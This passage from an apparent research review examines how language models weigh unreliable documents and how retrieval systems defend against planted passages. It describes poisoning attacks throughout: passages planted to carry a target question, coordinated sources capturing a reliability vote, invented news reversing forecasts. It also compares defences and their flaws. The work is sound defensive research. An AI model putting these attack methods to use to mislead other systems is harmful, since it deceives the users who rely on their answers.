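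General doubt cannot produce this improvement, because the model has to choose one of two observers and the swap effect rises only if it shifts towards the better one. The forced choice also means the test cannot detect a model that has come to doubt both. The closest check on good evidence is a version of each case in which a trusted record settles the question. All three models answered these correctly every time, with or without the added text. The instructions therefore didn't make them doubt conclusive evidence, but most good evidence is inconclusive, and these cases don't show whether the models came to doubt that too.

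The added text also made Qwen3.5-27B give a report less weight when the same messenger repeated it, although repetition should leave the weight unchanged. In the original cases, repetition hardly affected the model's choices. When the prompt restated the facts in prose, repetition shifted choices 26 points against the report. With the organised facts and the rule, the shift was 17 points in the same direction.

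In the original cases, moving the reports from before the initial record to after it in the prompt shifted the two larger models' choices by 42 and 27 points. Adding only irrelevant text reduced these shifts to 16 and 12 points. Without this control, an experimenter might have credited the whole improvement to the restated evidence.

Whether restating the evidence works depends on more than model size. In a separate test on 300 cases, Zhang and colleagues restated only the observers' exact scores. The swap effect rose to about 22 points in each of the two models that had responded before, but it stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B, which is newer and just as large. They didn't try the rule on that model.

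### A briefing on how false claims persuade

A track record doesn't help when nobody knows who made a claim. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, looked for a cue that works without knowledge of the source or the subject. They started with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers reviewed between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers merged the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fabricated information and appeals to fear.

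Guo and colleagues then used these patterns to instruct GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Playing one of 50 simulated American adults, the model rated how believable 280 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7, each in a separate conversation. All the claims were about events after its training cutoff. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources.

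Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. Asking it to consider accuracy left that gap unchanged. A briefing on persuasive tactics widened it to 1.61 points. Adding a reminder that such a tactic doesn't by itself make a claim false widened it further, to 2.06.

With this full briefing, belief in true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, while belief in false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63. That is better than selective discounting, which only requires good evidence to keep its influence. The briefing helped somewhat more with claims for which the model reported having no factual basis, where the gap between belief in true and false claims grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points.

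The reminder helped GPT-4o-mini less than the 2.06 suggests. It moved the model's ratings further apart but didn't make the model better at rating true claims above false ones. The chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one was 68% without a briefing and 81% to 82% with the tactics, whether or not the reminder was included.

The tactics helped Gemini 2.5 Flash only when combined with the reminder. On claims for which the model reported no factual basis, the tactics alone narrowed the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44 points. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones didn't fall. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96 points, and belief in true claims rose.

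Bayes' rule shows why a model might need the reminder. Suppose that 65% of false claims appeal to authority, but so do 50% of true ones, since honest reporters also quote experts. An appeal to authority then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of falsehood, which raises the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 57%. A model that took the tactic as proof of falsehood would reject half of the true claims. The briefing describes how false claims usually sound but doesn't give the percentage for true ones, because it draws on claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, more than three-quarters of which were false or misleading.

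The experiment has other weaknesses. When GPT-4o-mini had the briefing on tactics, it also had to name the tactics in each claim before rating it, so some of the improvement may come from writing an analysis first. A single model wrote the false claims, while journalists and officials wrote the true ones. The briefing may therefore have helped partly by drawing attention to differences in style. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to falsehoods written by AI.

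An attacker can read the same list of tactics. When Guo and colleagues gave it to the model writing the falsehoods, an evaluator without a briefing rated the claims more believable, at an average of 2.94 instead of 2.68. An evaluator with the full briefing rated the most convincing claims 0.32 points below the original 2.68. This test included no true claims, so an evaluator that doubted everything would have done at least as well. The attacker was also adding the tactics that the evaluator had learned to look for. A plainly worded falsehood, such as a wrong drug dose in a reference table, would be a harder test.

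### The same briefing given to people

The results were weaker when 749 American adults took part. Each read one of four briefings, or none, and rated 20 claims from the same set. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and had almost no effect on familiar ones.

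The briefing did not reduce belief in true claims, which averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group. But few people seem to have used what they had read. Those given the full briefing named one of the tactics in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for those given no briefing. Fewer people also finished the longer briefings (85% against 92%), so those who remained may have been more motivated than the rest.

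### What the successful instructions have in common

The instructions that worked best gave the model a usable cue and made it apply that cue. The briefing on tactics listed what to look for and required the model to name what it found. Zhang and colleagues put the track records next to the question and added a rule about using them. A general warning to be critical or a request to consider accuracy gives the model no new information and no specific step to carry out. Both had little effect, although the accuracy request helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a little.

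Several other results fit this explanation. Restating the track records without a rule gave the model the cue but didn't require it to use it, and the gain was much smaller. Ge and colleagues also required no such step when they added notes on publishers' records to real web pages, and accuracy rose by at most 2.3 points. Asking the model to rate the source required it to apply a cue but didn't supply one, so gaps in its own knowledge limited the gain. The people in the last experiment had the list of tactics but didn't have to go through it for each claim.

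Pradhan and Goley's checklist is only partly suited to this problem. It lists the right checks, but the model must still do the arithmetic in the middle of another task and decide how much a failed check should reduce its trust. The checklist helped every model tell valid from impossible statistics, though usually with some drawback or an unwanted increase in trust.

The rule didn't always work. Qwen3.5-9B was given both the restated records and the rule, and could name the better observer about 86% of the time, yet its swap effect stayed near zero. The rule still had some effect, since the model became 22 points more responsive to whether reports came from independent evidence. The two larger models also followed the rule only in part. They were told not to count copies as corroboration, and the prompt showed which reports were copies, but a second messenger passing on the same record still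 moved their choices by 14 and 17 points, almost exactly as much as before the rule.

Gemini's reaction to the tactics is the most instructive exception, because its judgement got worse even though it had a cue and had to apply it. A model also needs some idea of how much weight to give a cue, which the reminder roughly supplied. The obvious next step would be to include the actual likelihood ratio in the prompt, which none of these experiments did.

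The explanation is still a conjecture, because no experiment has varied the cue and the required step separately. Zhang and colleagues added their rule only to cases with restated facts, and Guo and colleagues always asked the model to name the tactics when they gave them. Some recent models may not need such instructions, since GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer with the better record under the original prompt.

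In ordinary use, supplying the right cue is harder, because a developer who writes an instruction in advance can't know whether the next bad document will contain an impossible interval or a perfectly consistent lie. An instruction to weigh sources by their track records helps little unless the model also has those records.

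## Can retrieval systems remove or down-weight unreliable documents?

Besides instructing the model to judge documents itself, developers can build defences around it. A system can remove suspicious documents before the model reads them, get a separate answer from each document and combine the answers, or give some sources more weight than others. These defences have no direct way to check whether a document is true, so they mostly rely on how well the documents agree with each other or with what the model learned in training.

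Most defences act only after the search. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, only 4 of 56 papers on defences focus on protecting the document collection, although that is where text is planted in most attacks.

### Removing documents that look alike

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, built a filter that works in two stages:

1. It sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by meaning, using lists of numbers like a retriever's. If the documents in a group are nearly identical, it removes them, because attackers often generate several versions of one false document.
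2. The model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining documents. It discards irrelevant or conflicting ones, then answers from its own knowledge or the documents, whichever it judges more reliable.

The table shows the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
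|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 |

The first stage relies on planted documents appearing in groups and resembling each other, so it is much less effective against a single planted document. A similar filter by Jiao and colleagues removes only groups of three or more, and it wrongly removed up to 10% of genuine documents.

The second stage relies on the model's knowledge of the subject. Even when every passage was planted, TrustRAG answered 83% of questions correctly, so those answers must have come from the model's training. That knowledge could do harm if the facts have changed since the training cutoff, because a true report that a museum has started charging admission would conflict with it just as a planted page would.

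### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which keeps a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and the system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, and every genuine one gives the right answer. If four are planted, the right answer wins the vote six to four. If five are planted, the vote is tied, so the system can tolerate at most four planted passages.

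The margin is usually smaller in real searches, because many genuine passages don't mention the answer and the model replies "I don't know" when it reads them alone. If only three passages give the right answer, it outvotes two planted passages but not three. If only one does, a single planted passage is enough to tie the vote.

A vote can also go wrong when nobody is attacking. Suppose nine older pages say that a museum is free, and the tenth is the museum's own announcement that it now charges. The system would pick the outdated answer and discard its best evidence because only one page contained it.

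Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model answer using only those keywords. With ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so this version also loses any fact found in only one passage.

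Xiang and colleagues tested a defence on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using ten Google results per question, one of them planted. The defence guaranteed a correct answer, whatever the planted passage said, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time with the defence, compared with 37% to 100% without it.

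The guarantee holds even if the planted passages all support each other, because it depends only on their number. Useful genuine passages must outnumber planted ones. However, the system counts passages rather than authors, so one person who publishes several pages can account for several passages.

The two teams disagree about how much RobustRAG reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Xiang and colleagues found little or no loss on most question-answering tests. Zhou and colleagues found that the keyword version reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions. A model that reads each passage alone can't combine facts from several passages, as HotpotQA requires, but that doesn't explain the loss on Natural Questions.

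### Using search rank as a sign of reliability

A simple vote counts an anonymous blog and a government registry equally. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search engine's ranking to favour some documents. It gets a separate answer from each document, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those documents to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

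In one example, two of five documents are planted. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with each other, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses 1, 2 and 3 because document 3 ranks above document 5.

In this version, rank only breaks ties, so three consistent documents at the bottom of the results would be chosen over two at the top. A second version, for larger numbers of documents, repeatedly samples small sets and favours those with higher reliability scores.

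Shen and colleagues prove that a planted document is very unlikely to be selected if at most a fifth of a large set of documents are planted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the system works as long as fewer than half are planted. Like RobustRAG's guarantee, this one assumes a limit on the number of planted documents but allows them to support each other.

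Researchers disagree about whether search rank is a trustworthy signal. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so attackers will struggle to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. Both may be right for different questions. Established sites compete for the top places on popular subjects, but in the tests by Liu and colleagues, AI search products cited newly published posts about invented topics within days.

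### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system can also estimate each source's reliability for itself. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this without any verified answers. Their method, RA-RAG, starts by giving every source the same weight and putting a set of factual questions to each one's documents. It then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

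1. For each question, it takes a weighted vote and treats the winning answer as correct.
2. It recalculates each source's reliability as the share of its answers that matched the winners, ignoring questions it couldn't answer.

With N sources, a source whose estimated reliability is w gets the weight

$$v = Nw - 1$$

When a user later asks a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable sources, selects a fixed number that have relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote among them.

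Judging sources by how much they agree works well when they make mistakes independently. Reliable sources agree on the right answer, and the wrong answers from unreliable sources tend to differ, so agreement is a sign of accuracy. In simulations with sources of varying reliability, Hwang and colleagues found that RA-RAG's weighted vote was more accurate than an unweighted one.

When sources coordinate, their agreement is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. Suppose that four honest sources are each right 70% of the time and make different mistakes, while three coordinated sources always give the same false answer. In the first round, the true answer has the most support only when all four honest sources are right, which happens 24% of the time. Exactly three are right 41% of the time, which produces a tie. If ties are split evenly, the false answer wins on 55% of the questions.

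The coordinated sources therefore get an estimated reliability of 55%, while each honest source gets only 39%. Their weights become 2.9 and 1.8 per source. In the next round, the three coordinated sources have a combined weight of 8.6, and the four honest ones have at most 7.0. The false answer now wins every time, so the method rates the coordinated sources as perfectly reliable and the honest ones as worthless.

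A minority has taken over because the method had no outside check on the truth. Questions with verified answers would prevent this, since the coordinated sources would get them all wrong, but someone would have to verify those answers, which Hwang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Counting the three sources as one would also help, but Bara proved that a system can't generally determine from the text alone which reports are independent.

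Similarity filters and votes also treat agreement in opposite ways. TrustRAG treats a group of nearly identical documents as a sign of an attack, while an unweighted vote treats it as strong support. If ten newspapers reprint the same true wire story, TrustRAG can mistake the copies for an attack, and the vote can count one report as ten.

Newer methods still need similar assumptions. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how each document changes the internal numbers of a separate model, and removes the documents whose effects differ most from the majority. Its proof assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted, and that the planted ones are clearly distinguishable from the rest in those numbers.

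### Most flagged documents may be genuine

Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, as in the earlier example of invented news, but only 1 document in 1,000 is planted. Out of 100,000 documents, it will flag 90 planted ones and 4,995 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of the documents it flags are planted.

If half the documents in a test were planted, about 95% of the documents flagged by the same filter would be planted. Tests with many planted documents can therefore make a filter look far more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. If only 1 document in 1,000 were planted, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of genuine documents for even half of its flags to be correct.

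False alarms would also remove at least one genuine document from 23% of searches, assuming each search returns five genuine documents and the filter's mistakes are independent. This does little harm if the remaining documents contain the same information, but users will miss the latest facts if only the removed page had them.

Some filters have much higher false-alarm rates than 5%. In tests on four document collections, Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first stage removed 24% of genuine documents. A contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG removed 42%. Removing so many documents doesn't necessarily ruin the answers. Shen and colleagues report that the full ReliabilityRAG system stayed accurate when there was no attack.

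### Clues that exist only in the test

Filters may also detect features of a test instead of false claims. The code released with *PoisonedRAG* starts every planted passage with the exact target question. Genuine passages rarely contain that question word for word, so a filter can do well just by detecting it.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. In 8, the planted text definitely included the question. In another 5, the text had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Two used text without the question, and the other 6 didn't provide enough information to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence used, so readers can't tell how much genuine evidence those defences would discard.

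Researchers rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard and removed the question from the original planted passages, changing nothing else. The share of planted passages the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Its ranking score, the chance that the filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one, fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

TrustRAG's results are uncertain for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues say they left the question out of their planted documents, and report that including it made little difference. But Kumar and Sahaym found that the released code includes the question.

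A filter can also stop catching planted documents while still ranking them as more suspicious than genuine ones. Suppose it flags any document with a suspicion score above 0.5. In the original test, planted documents score about 0.9 and genuine ones about 0.1. Without a feature that gave them away, the planted documents score 0.3, which is still higher than the genuine ones but too low for the filter to flag.

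Kumar and Sahaym trained their own filter to detect planted documents. After they removed document length as a clue in a medical collection, the filter's ranking score was still 0.95, but it missed 99% of planted documents at its normal threshold. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine documents, it missed 32%. A developer would have to know that the scores had shifted to make this correction, and couldn't tell that from the ranking score alone.

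### Defences can introduce new wrong answers

A defence that stops some attacks can also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right, for example by removing the genuine passage that led to the right answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) looked for such errors by having a model answer each question four times, once for each combination of planted text or none and defence or none.

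The first measure was the number of responses that contained the attacker's false answer. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented cases would have made the method look effective.

The defence looked better when they read those 40 pairs of responses. Sixteen of the 20 preventions were real, but only 6 of the 20 new errors were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. A second language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it. TrustRAG helped considerably, but it also misled the model on at least six questions that the model had handled correctly without it.

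The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. The table gives results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, again with one planted passage each.

| Defence | Contains the false answer (%) | Endorses the false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |
| Keyword method from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

The keyword method looks slightly better than TrustRAG in the first column and clearly worse in the second. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse more false answers, another case where a general warning did not help.

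Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retriever's relevance scores. With one planted passage, it stopped 59 of the 60 responses that contained the false answer. With five, it stopped none, because most of the passages were planted and their scores no longer stood out.

### The price on days without an attack

Discarding new information is especially harmful to forecasting systems, because they depend on it. Zhang and Stadie tested two defences on the systems they had misled with invented news. In the first, the forecasting model reads each article alone and removes any that it judges to be fabricated. Among forecasts that had opposed the attacker's side, this reduced the share that switched to it from 74% to 23%. But the filter also removed 34% of genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine new articles added as a comparison.

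The second defence follows the same principle as RobustRAG. It splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median. One invented article can affect only one of the eight forecasts, so the share that switched fell from 82% to 14%. The defence also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. It can't distinguish a false report from a true exclusive, because both appear in only one part.

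The two defences gave the strongest protection when used together. A single invented article then reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, about the same as the 9% that switched when Zhang and Stadie simply ran the undefended system again. Sixteen such articles reversed 18%.

The combination was expensive even when there was no attack:

- It changed 29% of forecasting decisions, compared with 9% for a repeat run without any defence.
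- It discarded 39% of the genuine news passages it read.
- The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.
- Each forecast took 48 calls to a model, instead of the single call a simple forecaster needs.

Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy, but the share-price forecasts had little accuracy even without the defence. The extra caution is still a warning sign because the defence reduced the influence of good evidence as well as bad, just as careful instructions made models distrust valid statistics.

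The combination also requires control of the search index, since someone has to divide the archive into separate parts. A company with its own document collection can do this, but a system that searches the open web can't. Open-web systems can use only the filter of the two defences, although they were the most likely to find the invented article.

Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring support from several independent sources and counting near-identical articles as one. They also propose giving less weight to events with only one source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor sometimes noticed that an event had only one source but rarely acted on it. Down-weighting these events wouldn't require an index that the developer controls, but it would delay the response to true exclusives, and nobody has yet measured how much genuine news it would discard.

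## Can training teach a model to weigh its sources?

Filters and votes leave the model unchanged, and they often protect it only by discarding genuine documents. Developers can instead train the model to keep a doubtful document but give it less weight. Whether this training produces good judgement depends on which answers the developer rewards and how many of the training documents are false.

### Following credibility labels

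One early method assumed that someone else had already rated each document's credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models such as ChatGPT made little use of credibility labels in a prompt, so they built training examples in which every document was labelled high, medium or low. For each example, they gave GPT-3.5 the right answer and had it write an explanation that reached that answer from the labelled documents. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to write similar explanations.

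The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question. In the tests, they also reflected its age and its source, each on a three-level scale:

$$\text{credibility} = \min(\text{relevance reduced for age},\ \text{source reliability})$$

A relevant, recent article from an unreliable source therefore gets a low label, roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 2 7B answered correctly. In the second column, 80% of the documents were outdated or irrelevant. In the third, 75% of the news articles were fake, and random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

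| Version of the model | Multi-step questions | Recent events | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no labels | 28.0 | 43.3 | 17.9 |
| No extra training, labels in the prompt | 37.6 | 48.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained without labels, labels in the prompt | 37.2 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Trained with labels | 50.9 | 82.6 | 44.2 |

Training with labels clearly helped with recent events. With fake news, the model trained without labels improved about three-quarters as much. That model also learned from plain answers instead of explanations, so the remaining difference may not come from the labels.

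The method teaches a model to use labels, but someone still has to supply good ones. In the fake-news test, the labels were always right because the experimenters knew which articles a language model had invented. On three other sets of questions, replacing relevance-based labels with perfect ones raised the trained model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 points.

### Paying less attention to doubtful text

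Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, used credibility scores without any training. A language model contains hundreds of *attention heads*, components that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Their method reduces the attention that some of these heads give to documents with low scores. For a document with score s, it multiplies the attention weights by

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

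and rescales them to add up to 1. To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues measured how much changing each one reduced the probability of a false answer in 100 examples. The choice matters. Changing every head in Llama 3 8B, instead of only the chosen ones, lowered its accuracy on quiz questions from 64.4% to 51.5%.

The next table shows percent accuracy on the same quiz questions. Every column after the first is for tests with one false document added to four retrieved from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 supplied the scores in the last two columns.

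| Model | Four Wikipedia documents | One false document added | CrAM, perfect scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | Low-scored documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 57.7 |

CrAM undid most of the damage, but with realistic scores it was only 2 to 5 points better than removing the suspicious documents. The false documents sometimes mentioned the correct answer. For example, one might say that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Deng and colleagues think this is why models occasionally did better with a false document than without one.

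The formula always gives the lowest-scored document a weight of zero, however good that document is. If four newspapers score 10 and a fifth scores 9, the chosen heads give the fifth no weight, just as they would a forgery with a score of 1. The main tests always included a false document, so they don't show how much this weakness lowers accuracy when every document is good.

### Choosing between memory and a document

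In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to make the comparison itself. They aimed for *situated faithfulness*, meaning that the model answers correctly whether the document is right or wrong.

The researchers built their training examples from the model's own arguments. When Llama 3 8B had answered a question wrongly, they gave it a correct document and asked it to explain why the document was right. They then told it, falsely, that its own answer was right and asked it to defend that answer. The first argument became the preferred response and the second the rejected one. When the model had answered correctly, the preferred argument defended its answer.

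They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is that probability before training. The preferred response is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

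Averaged over six sets of questions, the results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

| Method | Correct with a right document (%) | Correct with a wrong document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt to use the document | 91.8 | 10.2 |
| Prompt to compare both answers | 79.5 | 27.5 |
| The same comparison after training | 82.5 | 42.3 |

Training improved on the comparison prompt in both columns, so it did not simply make the model more sceptical. But the comparison itself had a cost. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the trained model lost 9.3 points when the document was right and gained 32.1 when it was wrong. It would therefore be more accurate overall only if the share of wrong documents exceeded

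$$\frac{9.3}{9.3 + 32.1} \approx 22\%$$

On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, that threshold was 44%. Accuracy on FreshQA when the model was given a correct document fell from 91.3% to 70.0%, perhaps because the model sometimes preferred its outdated knowledge.

In one example, the question was which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, and the document wrongly said Philadelphia. Before training, the model recalled that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but still chose Philadelphia, partly because the document's detail suggested an author who knew the city well. After training, it noticed the contradiction and answered Chicago.

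This approach cannot improve accuracy much further. Llama 3 8B answered 47.4% of the questions correctly without any document, and that is the limit because a wrong document cannot supply an answer the model doesn't know. The trained model was already close, at 42.3%. For questions it cannot answer from its own knowledge, it would need information about the source.

The mix of training documents also matters. Suppose a developer trains a model on yes-or-no questions, each paired with a document, and the documents give the right answer half the time. Such a document has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the model does best by ignoring it. If the documents people use are right 95% of the time, their likelihood ratio is 19, and the developer has trained the model to ignore good evidence.

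### Why training only to resist makes a model stubborn

The clearest comparison of one-sided and balanced training comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss quiz questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program generated several possible replies, some written to persuade and others to accept or resist persuasion. It scored each reply y by adding up the correct answers in that reply and in everything that followed from it:

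$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ after } y} s(y')$$

The sum covers the direct replies to y, whose scores include later turns. If a reply gives the right answer and two later replies also give it, the first reply scores 3. A reply that only says "I disagree" can also score well if it leads the conversation to the right answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the same kind of preference training, with pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 70B only on cases where it should resist persuasion, another only on cases where it should accept it, and a third on an equal mix. They tested how often an opponent could talk each version into a false claim. In a separate test, they replied to the model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which contains no evidence.

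| Training | Adopted the false claim (%) | Correct before the challenge (%) | Correct after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accepting only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resisting only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The version trained to resist did best on false claims. It also hardly changed after the challenge, but it had been right only 44% of the time beforehand. That figure varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 27.8), so at least one run probably damaged the model badly.

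One would expect this training to make a model stubborn. If the examples reward a model only for keeping its answer, it can get a perfect score without considering the other speaker's argument. It can do the same on the false-claim test.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a test in which the model should keep its answer half the time and change it the other half. A model that always kept its answer, or always changed it, would score 50%. Three models averaged 48.9% before training and 63.9% after training both to resist bad corrections and to accept good ones, so they had become somewhat better at telling when to change an answer. Models trained only to resist also rejected good corrections, while those trained only to accept believed bad ones.

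Balanced training also helped when models worked together. Before this training, when a 70-billion-parameter model debated an 8-billion-parameter one, their accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which spoke first. After training, the order hardly mattered, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

The models still had not learned to weigh sources. They changed their answers when they already assigned a high probability to the alternative and a low probability to their own answer, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made little difference. This helps them reject absurd claims but not plausible errors, such as a maximum dose of 36 mg instead of 30 mg.

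Xu and colleagues ran a similar risk when they tried to make a model less likely to abandon facts it had learned. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had previously got wrong, then trained it to give the same answers after reading related or irrelevant text. When the prompt contained misleading messages and texts, the model answered correctly 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the better of two simpler methods.

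This training rewards a model for keeping its answer regardless of the context, and the main tests contained no true corrections. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the training to protect false beliefs from corrective evidence. They used only facts that don't change over time, for which ignoring the context does the least harm. A model trained this way on a museum's admission price could reject the museum's own announcement of a new price.

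### Ignoring repetition without ignoring the source

Schuster and colleagues found that a social media account's table could outweigh a government source if the model saw the table twice. They therefore trained Gemma-3-4B to answer as though it had seen each table only once, while keeping its preferences between sources.

The method uses two copies of the model. A frozen copy, the teacher, provides the target probabilities, and training adjusts the other copy, the student. Let U be a prompt without repetition and R the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimises

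$$0.2\, D\big(\text{teacher}(U) \,\|\, \text{student}(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(\text{teacher}(U) \,\|\, \text{student}(R)\big)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

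Suppose the teacher gives a registry's version a 60% probability when each table appears once. If repeating a post lowers the student's probability to 30%, D is about 0.19. If the student's answer to the unrepeated prompt is unchanged, the total penalty is 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. The penalty is zero when the student gives the registry's version 60% in both cases.

Schuster and colleagues trained a model on tables from newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources. They also added a prompt about source credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt.

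| Measure, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repeating the table with no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repeating the social media table | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Before training, repeating the post easily outweighed the model's small preference for the government source. After training, the model favored the government's version by about 2 points even when the post was repeated. This is close to selective discounting, because the model largely stopped responding to repetition, which adds no evidence, but still responded to the source.

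The method might also make a model undervalue real corroboration. When two different accounts posted the same table, the trained model responded more like it did to a single table with both names above it, a format that had barely affected the original models. That is appropriate if one account copied the other, but not if both had checked independently. The training also preserves any mistakes the original model makes about which sources are better, because it takes its preferences from that model. Schuster and colleagues tested only one small model on forced choices between tables, and they note that the result may not carry over to realistic documents.

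### When developers reward faithfulness to the document

Developers often want a model to follow the document it is given rather than resist it. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, not what such contracts usually say. Pan and colleagues cite *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2023), which trained models on altered documents so that the models would put the document ahead of what they had already learned.

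Training a model to match its answers to a document can reward false answers. Suppose a document gives the maximum dose of oxybutynin as 300 mg instead of 30 mg. If the grader checks only whether the answer matches the document, it gives full marks for 300 mg and none for 30 mg. A grader that penalises every statement missing from the document would also mark the model down for adding that the figure looks wrong.

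The two aims conflict less when the question is clear. "What does this leaflet say?" and "How much can I safely take?" need different answers, even when the leaflet is the same. A developer could reward the model for answering the first question with 300 mg, and the second with the usual maximum and a warning about the leaflet. Training examples that never distinguish the two questions don't teach the model to tell which one the user means.

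### What ordinary training did to one model

Pradhan and Goley examined whether the usual assistant training improves a model's judgement of evidence. OLMo 3 was useful for this because they could test it at several stages of training. It learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

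They repeated the workplace chats in which one analyst disagrees with three other sources. The table shows differences in her influence, measured by the Source Preference Index.

| Training stage | Suitable method with valid statistics, compared with the figure alone | Suitable method, compared with an unsuitable one | Valid statistics, compared with impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | +0.61 | +0.44 | +0.02 |
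| Preferences | +0.50 | +0.39 | +0.02 |
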